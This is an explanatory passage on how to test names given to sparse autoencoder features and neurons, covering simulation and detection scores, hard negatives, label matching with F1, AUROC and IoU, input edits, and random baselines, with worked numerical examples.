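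For sparse features, the score hardly tests the degree claim, even though the simulator predicts amounts. Suppose a feature is zero on 96 of 100 tokens and has activations of 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the other four. A simulator that predicts 1 for those four tokens and 0 for the rest gets a correlation of 0.95, although its predictions don't show which activation is strongest. Testing the degree claim requires a separate correlation for the active tokens alone.

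The choice of texts can also inflate the score. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers usually mix the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random ones, because scoring hundreds of texts for each feature would be expensive. A random text rarely activates a sparse feature, so nearly all the active examples are strong ones, and a name that fits only those can score well. This may be one reason Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that the highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons made so many wrong predictions.

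### Cheaper scores

A sparse feature varies mostly in whether it is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore score a description by how well it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, which takes less compute than predicting the feature's activation on every token. They propose four such scores.

- *Detection*: a model reads the description and several texts, and decides which of the texts activate the feature.
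- *Fuzzing*: some tokens in each text carry a mark, and the model decides whether they are the tokens that the description predicts.
- *Surprisal*: a language model calculates how much more probable each text becomes when the description precedes it, compared with a fixed filler description.
- *Embedding*: a small network turns the description and the texts into vectors, and the similarity between them serves as the prediction.

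A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a description names the token but leaves out the context. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" in reports about tennis, and its description is "the word 'the'". The description does well on fuzzing because it picks out the right tokens within a tennis report, but badly on detection because nearly every text contains "the".

Researchers often summarise such results with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

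The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the feature is, so a feature can have a high AUROC and very low recall. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and the judge says "yes" to 90% of the active texts and 10% of the inactive ones. The AUROC is 0.90. But in a collection of 1,000 texts, the judge says "yes" to about 101, and only about one of those activates the feature. If the judge applies the description correctly, the feature's recall is below 1%.

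All four scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of its inputs and a detection score of only 0.6, yet activating it made the model write words associated with reputation. For such cases they propose a fifth score. A language model reads text written with and without the feature artificially activated, and the score measures how much more probable the description becomes with the activation. This score tests a different claim from the other four, about how the feature can affect the output.

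Scores from different pipelines are hard to compare. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the simulator gives one number for each text instead of one for each token. The paper's main finding is that pipeline choices dominate the variance in the scores.

The scores do not depend on how a description was produced, so they can also test descriptions written without example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They add this direction to the model's internal vectors while it processes a fixed prompt, and the model then generates a description. They trained the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, on 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

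On three sets of unseen features, a model judged that 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the new descriptions agreed with those in Neuronpedia. Before this training, the figures were below 3%. The highest result comes from 200 features near the start of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training had prioritised. Agreement with Neuronpedia is only indirect evidence, because its descriptions come from top-ranked texts and can be wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new description is "forever", the token on which the feature is consistently strongest. The new descriptions still need to be tested against activations, because a feature's decoder direction doesn't determine which inputs activate it.

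### Easy and hard negatives

A detection score depends heavily on which inactive texts, or negatives, the judge must reject. If a feature responds only to tennis, the description "racket sports" still separates its active texts from random ones almost perfectly, because few random texts are about any racket sport. Adding inactive texts about badminton would show that the description is too broad. One way to find hard negatives like these is to choose texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test.

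Delisle and Tan compared random and hard negatives on sparse autoencoders for eight language models. They chose 100 active features at random from each and tested descriptions on up to 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts and 50 hard negatives per feature. The hard negatives were texts that did not activate the feature but did activate another feature with a similar direction. The table gives the average AUROC when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small judged the texts.

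| Model under study | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The average over the eight models falls from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with hard negatives. Guessing would give 0.5, so about 40% of the apparent success above chance disappears. With random negatives, the features of Gemma-2-9B also seem easier to describe than those of GPT-2, but with hard negatives the two are level. When the two models swapped roles, the average was slightly lower with random negatives, at 0.76, and still 0.68 with hard negatives.

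Hard negatives are especially useful for finding absorption. If a "dog" feature has absorbed the dogs from a "pet" feature, texts about dogs are likely to appear among the "pet" feature's hard negatives. The judge will mark them as fitting the description "pets", which lowers the score. The score should fall if the name is supposed to cover all pets, and the researcher can see from these texts which pets the feature misses.

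### Important features without a name

The sample of features also affects the average score. In each autoencoder, Delisle and Tan tested the 100 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. When Qwen wrote the descriptions and the negatives were chosen at random, these features averaged 0.47 to 0.57 in five of the eight models, which is close to chance.

The cause is massive activations, the very large values that some language models produce in a few coordinates. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can reproduce this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. If the only limit is on the number of active features, the loss doesn't favour either solution, so the learned features depend on the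 random starting point of training. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Removing one of the features that cancel breaks the cancellation, which makes that feature look important.

Delisle and Tan then trained new autoencoders on vectors without the dominant direction and added that direction back to the reconstruction. The most important features in the same five models now scored 0.72 to 0.76. When the two language models swapped roles, the improvement was smaller, from 0.59–0.67 to 0.70–0.74. The scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, where they had been high from the start.

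A low score may therefore mean that the autoencoder has split one direction among features that have no separate meanings, in which case a better description won't help. For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features.

### Starting from new inputs

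The scores above rely on texts already collected. In the reverse test, a person or a model starts from the name and writes new inputs that fit it, and the researcher counts how many of them activate the feature. This tests recall, and it can include cases that the collection lacks. For "tennis", the new headlines should include some that mention neither rackets nor famous players, because a model asked for tennis headlines will tend to produce the most typical ones. Near misses, such as headlines about badminton, would test whether the feature also activates on inputs that don't fit the name.

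A related test doesn't need a name. Tian and colleagues measured how often a feature remains active on texts similar to those that activate it, and called this its sensitivity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases, which change the wording of a text but keep its meaning. For feature *i*, they define

*S*<sub>i</sub> = E[P(feature *i* is active on *x′*)],

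where the average is over texts *x* that activate the feature, and *x′* is a paraphrase of *x*.

Huang and colleagues studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input, trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and *k* from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Features active on at least half of the inputs stayed above 0.95. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. The average sensitivity of rare features was 0.645 with *k* = 32, 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference.

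A larger *k* admits features with weaker scores that lie close together. In one example, a rare feature ranked last of the 128 active features, 0.022 above the cut-off. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to rank 155 and became inactive. Among the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A feature can therefore match its name at high activations but respond unreliably at low ones, so it makes sense to report sensitivity by activation band as well.

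Peng and colleagues found that allowing more active features, a remedy for absorption, restored a general feature for words beginning with *a*. But Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the same change can make rare features less stable, even as it improves the reconstruction. Someone who raises the limit on active features should therefore check sensitivity again.

They also tried to fix the problem during training by adding a loss term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. Before this change, the same autoencoders had a sensitivity of 0.585 on the first set of texts, so sensitivity also depends on which texts are used. The added loss term had no clear effect in Gemma-2-9B.

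Low sensitivity to paraphrases counts against a name only if the paraphrases still fit the name. A feature for the word "regression", for example, should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

### Explanation scores for images

In text, a description can refer to particular tokens, which a simulator can read, but images need to be captioned first. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a model caption each square. An explainer then read the captions and activations from five images that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. A simulator read that description and the captions of five other strongly activating images and five random ones, then predicted the activation on each square. The score was again the correlation between the predicted and true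 activations.

The researchers first checked that the captions carried useful information. In one setting, the average score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 after they shuffled the captions. They then compared the model, from Google's Gemma family, with 16 people who did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

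That interval is consistent with anything from weak to strong agreement. The correlation is also across images, so it shows that people and the model tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. Most users of the score want to know whether people and the model would agree on which features are easier to interpret. The correlation doesn't show this, and two features are too few to find out. The 14 images exclude six on which the feature was zero everywhere, because the correlation is undefined for those. The model correctly gave all zeros for four of the six.

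Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the explanation score with six other common measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and image collection. The measures included reconstruction quality, the number of active features, and a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Only three pairs of measures correlated more strongly than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what the researchers expected. The explanation score did not correlate strongly with any other measure.

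These measures can disagree sharply. The combination with the highest explanation score, 0.43, had the second-lowest monosemanticity score, 0.001. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an explanation score of only 0.16. Reconstruction quality can reasonably disagree with the other two, since a good reconstruction isn't evidence that people can name the features. But the explanation and monosemanticity scores are both supposed to measure interpretability, and a researcher would choose very different autoencoders depending on which score they used.

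Neither score is an obvious standard for judging the other. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that captions leave out visual detail, so a low explanation score may result from a poor caption or a weak simulator rather than an unclear feature. Their average scores, from 0.02 to 0.43, are also hard to interpret without knowing what random features would score or how well each feature matches human labels.

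## Comparing a feature with labelled attributes

If people have already labelled which inputs have an attribute, a researcher can compare a feature with those labels directly. The comparison needs no caption, description or simulator, and it covers every labelled input instead of a sample.

### Precision, recall, F1 and the ROC area

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 headlines carry the label "tennis". A feature is active on 1,000 headlines, and 300 of those have the label.

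- *Precision* is the share of the feature's active inputs that have the attribute: 300/1,000 = 0.30.
- *Recall* is the share of the inputs with the attribute on which the feature is active: 300/2,000 = 0.15.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.30 × 0.15 / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.20. It is high only if both are high. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, the ordinary average would be about 0.5, but F1 is 0.02.

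The 100 highest-ranked headlines may still all be about tennis. Someone who read only those would call the feature "tennis", although 70% of the headlines that activate it are about something else and 85% of tennis headlines don't activate it. The feature does carry some information about tennis, since 30% of the headlines that activate it are labelled "tennis", compared with 2% of all headlines.

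All three scores require a threshold above which the feature counts as active. In this example, the threshold is zero. If only the top 100 headlines counted as active, precision would rise to 1.00, recall would fall to 0.05, and F1 would drop to about 0.10. For a signed feature, the researcher should choose the threshold using inputs outside the test set.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of the detection scores does not depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a random tennis headline has a higher activation than a random non-tennis headline, with ties counting as half. If the 200 tennis headlines below the top 100 are spread evenly among the other active headlines, the AUROC is about 0.57. This is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because most pairs tie at zero.

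### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 such scores on neurons with a known best label. In one test, they removed half of the positive labels at random, as if the name were too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, as if the name were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons for which each score fell, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

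| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| ROC area | 53% | 100% |
| Correlation with the labels | 99% | 100% |

The ROC area can be misleadingly high for rare attributes. Suppose a feature has the same positive activation on the 1,000 inputs out of 100,000 that have an attribute, and is zero elsewhere. Removing half of the labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but the ROC area only from 1 to 0.9975. The 500 inputs that lost their label are a tiny part of the 99,500 that now count as negatives, so a name that covers only half of the inputs that activate the feature still gets a nearly perfect ROC area.

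Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks correct names above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and the ROC area 0.76. They suggest that F1 loses information by reducing each activation to on or off, and that no single threshold suits all neurons.

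### Network Dissection

The best-known early use of labels is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which assembled images with labels for 1,197 attributes, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the attribute appears. The features were image-network units that each have a separate activation for every location in the image.

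For each unit, they set the threshold so that its activation exceeded it at 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They then enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and measured how far the active region overlapped with the labelled one:

IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

IoU stands for intersection over union. *M* is the set of pixels where the unit's activation is above its threshold, *L* is the set of pixels with the label, and the sums run over the images. The unit takes the name of the attribute with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

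IoU ranks names in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). The IoU cutoff of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08, and the tennis feature, with an IoU of 300/2,700 = 0.11, would easily pass. The cutoff is this low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the image area and an attribute covers 5% of it, the IoU can't exceed 0.10 even if the active region lies entirely inside the labelled one. If the attribute covers more than 12.5% of the area, the IoU can't reach 0.04.

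Bau and colleagues asked people to check the automatic names for units in AlexNet. Among units that people had been able to name, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few labels for simple patterns. A unit that responds to an attribute missing from the labels will score badly even if people can easily recognize the attribute.

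They also compared the units with random rotations of the same layer. After a rotation, the number of different attributes that matched a unit fell by 80%, so this network's original axes matched the attributes better than random axes did. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for BERT's coordinates, but their annotators only had to notice some pattern in ten sentences, a much weaker requirement than overlap with labelled regions.

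Marking pixels is slow, so Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, used labels for whole images and gave each neuron the name with the highest area under the ROC curve. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, and a name could combine several of these, such as "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck". For the output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct name is the class itself, the method found the correct name for 73% to 87% of neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection.

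Names for inner neurons showed the bias towards narrow labels. For one neuron, a name combining three vehicles covered 0.3% of the images and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required the name to cover at least 1% of the images, the best name they found for that neuron covered 1.6% and had an area of 0.82.

The ROC area comes with a significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, but a significant result is weaker evidence when the label was chosen as the best match among many. If a neuron had nothing to do with any of the 1,473 labels, about 74 of them would pass at the usual 5% level. Sparse features also require care with ties, because Bykov and colleagues' formula gives ties no credit, which would lower the tennis feature's area from 0.57 to 0.15.

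Some researchers generate the labelled images instead of collecting them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, uses the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a neuron separates images generated for a label from unrelated images. Some of the unrelated images may also contain the attribute, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated inputs and precision on existing ones.

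### Matching an attribute to one feature or a small group

Network Dissection searches for the label that best matches a given feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) reverse this search in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looking for the features that best match a given label. They used photographs of birds from the CUB collection, labelled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and everyday scenes from the COCO collection, labelled for 80 kinds of object. Two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, turned each photograph into a vector.

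Klotz and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on these vectors, using four designs. TopK keeps the 32 largest values for each image. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch of images, so one image can use more features than another. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

They first gave each attribute the single feature with the highest F1, counting any activation above zero as active. This can underrate an autoencoder that has split an attribute among several features. They therefore also built groups of up to three features with a greedy procedure:

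1. List the images that have the attribute.
2. Choose the feature that best matches the images on the list.
3. Remove from the list the images on which this feature is active.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has three features, stopping earlier if the next feature would not raise the F1 of the whole group.

The group counts as active when at least one of its features is, which is a logical OR. (The paper's formula for the final score shows the symbol for AND, but the algorithm uses OR.)

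The best single feature may be a poor first member of a group. Suppose 100 images have a striped breast. Feature A is active on 80 of them and on 50 other images, which gives an F1 of 0.70. Feature B is active on 50 of the 100 and nowhere else, for an F1 of 0.67. A group that starts with A can never lose its 50 errors, so its F1 can't exceed 0.80. A group that starts with B and adds a feature for 40 of the remaining 50 images reaches 0.95. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing members by a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision,

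*F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), with β = 0.5,

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. This gives A 0.65 and B 0.83. The final score of the group is still its ordinary F1.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every autoencoder design. The gain depends on choosing features that complement each other. On COCO, groups of up to ten features from a Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048 features averaged 0.40 when the greedy procedure chose them, but only 0.16 when they were the ten features with the highest individual F1. Both scores are after subtracting a baseline for chance. In a test on birds that allowed up to 20 features, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. If an attribute needs more than ten, Klotz and colleagues consider that the autoencoder has not properly learned it.

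### Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by chance. Suppose 30 of 1,000 images have an attribute and each feature is active on 30 images chosen at random. The best of 128 such features will most often share four images with the attribute, for an F1 of 0.13. The best of 4,096 will usually share five or six, for an F1 of 0.17 to 0.20. Using the same labels to choose the best feature and to score it includes these chance matches in the result.

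Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running the whole matching procedure on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracting its score. That score rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, for both encoders and both collections, so comparing dictionary sizes without the correction would favour larger dictionaries.

They used the same baseline to check other measures of interpretability. The label-matching scores fell clearly when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders. A monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a measure of whether the features preserve each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Neither of these last two measures can therefore serve as evidence that training has produced features people can name.

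On birds, even the best groups scored well below linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels. The encoders' vectors therefore contain much more information about the labelled attributes than single features or groups of three recover.

### Changing one attribute of the input

A feature can match a label without responding to the labelled attribute. In one autoencoder with 2,048 features, the feature that best matched the COCO label "sports ball" had four tennis pictures at the top of its ranking, but only two clearly showed a ball. The feature may respond to courts, rackets and players, and match the label because balls tend to appear with them. No score computed from the original photographs can rule this out if the ball and its surroundings nearly always occur together.

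Removing the ball from a tennis scene and leaving everything else in place helps show whether a feature responds to balls or to tennis scenes, because only a feature for balls should switch off. Klotz and colleagues made such pairs by editing images with the generative model Flux2. For birds, they replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs after checking. For COCO, they removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene and kept 2,534 pairs. They didn't add objects to COCO scenes because the results would often look implausible, such as a car where a table had been.

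Their test score, TAPAScore, uses the groups already matched to each attribute. A group scores +1 on a pair if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it doesn't change. The final score is

TAPAScore = Δ<sub>add</sub> − Δ<sub>rem</sub>,

where Δ<sub>add</sub> is the average for the groups matched to the added attributes and Δ<sub>rem</sub> is the average for those matched to the removed ones. Suppose the first kind switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, so Δ<sub>add</sub> is 0.35. If the second kind switch off in 30% and on in 10%, Δ<sub>rem</sub> is −0.20 and the score is 0.55. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where Δ<sub>add</sub> is always zero.

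Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero on both collections. Trained autoencoders that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. With CLIP's vectors for birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. This may be because a larger dictionary contains more features for things that merely accompany an attribute, and the matching procedure can't distinguish them from features for the attribute itself.

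The pattern varied with the design and the encoder. JumpReLU's groups showed no such decline on birds, and TopK's decline was milder with DINOv2. On COCO, three of the four designs responded worse to the edits at the largest sizes, while Matryoshka's groups did best at 2,048. Across all the COCO autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors, the match score for groups was almost uncorrelated with TAPAScore, and the match score for single features was negatively correlated with it. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderate dictionary sizes and reporting both scores.

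On both collections, TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features matched labelled attributes less well when they allowed 64 or 128 active features per image than when they allowed 32. Someone who raises this limit to counter absorption should also check the result against labels.

Neither of Klotz and colleagues' scores tests the degree claim, because both reduce activations to on or off. The researchers tried a matching method that uses activation strength, but the groups found with it responded less reliably to the edits.

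### Controls for the edit itself

A feature may react to the editing rather than to the attribute. Klotz and colleagues found that, among groups matched to attributes an edit was not meant to change, an average of 21% changed state in the bird pairs and 12% in the COCO pairs. They consider these rates low, but 21% is not negligible. In TAPAScore, switches in opposite directions cancel out. On birds, any shift that affects added and removed attributes equally also cancels out. The COCO score lacks this second safeguard, so an edit that tended to switch features off in general would raise it.

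In text, an edit can be as small as one word. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares sentences that begin "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders in five language models to pairs of sentences in which one follows a grammatical rule and the other breaks it. The pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

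When a test removes an attribute by deleting a word, the rest of the sentence must not carry the same attribute. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests sentiment by deleting a word such as "wonderful", but only from sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words. A sentence with two such words would still express sentiment after the deletion.

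Edits also differ in size, and a larger edit may change more features regardless of its content. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) examines this in models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Some features seemed to respond especially strongly when the researchers removed alpha waves, a common rhythm. Much of this difference disappeared when the control edits distorted the recording by the same amount. In unedited recordings, the selected features were associated with the strength of alpha waves, but some rose with it and others fell, so "alpha detector" was too simple a name. For text, a comparable control would replace an unrelated word in the same sentence and check that the network's vector moves about as far as it does for the original edit.

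### Labels, unlabelled attributes and use

Errors in the labels limit every score that relies on them. In the bird collection, Klotz and colleagues found a group of features that matched "orange upperparts", but three of its four strongest images showed birds with orange underparts. These images counted as errors, although the features seem to track orange. In another case, the features detected a striped breast that the label missed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids such errors by constructing artificial vectors from 16,384 known features, so precision and recall can be calculated exactly. These features have no meaning for people, however, so the benchmark can only test whether an autoencoder recovers them, not whether people could name them.

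The edits contain mistakes too. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag suspicious pairs and inspected those by hand. In a blind check of bird pairs the classifier had not flagged, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Reviewers looked at every COCO pair in the final set, though usually only one person judged each.

Labels also can't reveal features for things nobody labelled, such as a kind of background or lighting. Rare attributes are hard to assess too. None of the four strongest images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to the small number of such birds in the collection.

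Even a feature that matches its label and responds correctly to every edit may play no part in the network's output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out the same limitation in *Network Dissection*, where a unit's overlap with a labelled region doesn't show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the attribute.

Testing whether the network uses the feature requires separate controls. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that replacing a network's vector with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect combines both changes. Running the network with the unedited reconstruction shows how much of the effect comes from the missing part, and making an equally large change to another feature shows whether the effect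 is specific to the feature being tested. According to the survey, even an effect that survives these controls needs further evidence before it is used to explain how the unmodified network works.

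## What random features score on the same tests

Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder because features with random weights also match some labels. Other tests need a similar comparison. An explanation score of 0.80 is impressive if random features average 0.50, but not if they average 0.79.

Random features can do well partly because people find themes in arbitrary groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the lists of sentences drawn at random. Random features can also do well because similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. Suppose 20,000 headlines cover 1,000 topics, and all the headlines on one topic have nearly the same vector. Some topic must rank highest along any direction, so the top twenty headlines will mostly share one or two topics, and a reader could name almost any direction after those topics.

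### Random directions in a trained network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that ranked highest on single units of image networks with those that ranked highest on random combinations of units. They found both groups equally meaningful, but they judged the images by eye and gave no scores.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used labelled images to test the idea that all directions in a network's representation are equally meaningful. When they rotated the axes, 80% of the matched attributes disappeared, which contradicts that idea. They also tried partial rotations and found that larger ones left fewer matches. The rotated representation was still about as useful. When they retrained the network's later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated axes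 and 51.9% with the original ones.

The top images for some rotated directions, including one for heads, looked highly consistent, but these directions overlapped less with the labels over the whole collection.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream of a small language model with random directions, the stream's original coordinates, principal components and independent components. They used simulation scoring on 150 features of each kind. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about as high as independent components in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer.

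The scores varied widely even in an early layer. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring of these was described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

The comparison also gave the autoencoder an advantage. Its features have a learned cut-off that removes weak activations, while Cunningham and colleagues only set the negative values of random directions and coordinates to zero. A random direction can therefore be active on about half of all tokens. A stricter baseline would give each random direction a cut-off that makes it active as rarely as the feature being tested.

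Neurons might also have been a stronger baseline than residual stream coordinates. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that units already present in a transformer come close to matching autoencoders in interpretability.

### Testing thousands of features

When a dictionary has many features, some meaningless ones can pass by chance. If 1,000 meaningless features each have a 1% chance of passing, 10 will pass on average. If 50 features pass in total, up to about a fifth of them may be meaningless.

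The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pass among 1,000 features to 5%, each feature must reach *p* = 0.00005. In the five-item intruder test, the probability of guessing at least 12 of 20 answers correctly is about 0.0001, so 12 would no longer be enough. A feature would need 13, for which the probability is about 0.000015.

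This rule is strict, and a researcher who wants a list of promising features may accept a few errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false passes instead. It sorts the *m* features by *p*-value and finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p*<sub>(k)</sub> ≤ *kq*/*m*,

where *q* is the acceptable share. The first *k* features pass. With 1,000 features and *q* = 0.10, the fiftieth feature needs a *p*-value of at most 0.005. At that threshold, 1,000 meaningless features would produce about five passes, or a tenth of the fifty.

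Searching many features for the one that best matches an attribute also inflates that feature's score, as it did in Klotz and colleagues' larger dictionaries. If 10,000 features respond at random to 100 headlines, half of them about tennis, the best feature will typically classify about 69 correctly. It should get only about 50 right on another 100 such headlines, so researchers need to select the feature on one set and score it on another.

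Testing on a second set of headlines rules out matches that arose by chance in the first, but a random direction can also have a real, weak connection with tennis. The more directions a researcher tries, the stronger the best connection will be, and it will persist on new headlines. To detect this effect, the researcher has to run the same search over the same number of random features.

Another control is to shuffle the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the "tennis" labels among the headlines, repeats the entire search and records the best score. Doing this many times shows how high a search of that size can score by chance. *ClasSAE* (2026) trains autoencoders to align their features with ImageNet classes, and applies the same control to training by including a version trained on shuffled class labels.

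*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares features with artificial copies called knockoffs. A knockoff keeps a feature's statistical relationships with the other features but has no link of its own to the label. A classifier receives the originals and the copies together, and a feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it more than on its copy by a large enough margin. The paper applied this test to 512 autoencoder features from a 70-million-parameter language model, using sentiment as the label.

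The highest-scoring feature was active on 74% of inputs, while another high-scoring one was active on only 5.2%. Both help predict sentiment, but the first was active on too many inputs to be named "positive review" without further tests.

### What each baseline keeps

"Random" can refer to the network, the autoencoder or only some of the autoencoder's weights. Each choice tests a different explanation for a high score.

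| Baseline | What stays learned | What is random | What an equally high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction in a trained network | The representation | The direction | Many directions would do as well |
| Autoencoder trained on an untrained network | The autoencoder | The network's weights | The network's training may not be responsible |
| Untrained autoencoder on a trained network | The representation | All the autoencoder's weights | Training the autoencoder did not improve this score |
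| Partly frozen autoencoder | The representation and the other weights | The frozen weights | Learning the frozen weights was unnecessary for this score |

### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and others on copies of the same models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

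In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Both scored well above a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. That control scored close to chance, so the test could detect features with no consistent meaning.

The control also suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, the word "serve" starts with the same vector each time it occurs, and later layers can preserve much of this regularity. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix. If the incoming vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* contains a few active features and *D* their directions, then

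*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The features' directions change, but the same features are active. So an autoencoder may learn a feature for "serve" even though the network has learned nothing about tennis. Heap and colleagues' simulations also suggest that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but the paper doesn't establish which effect matters more.

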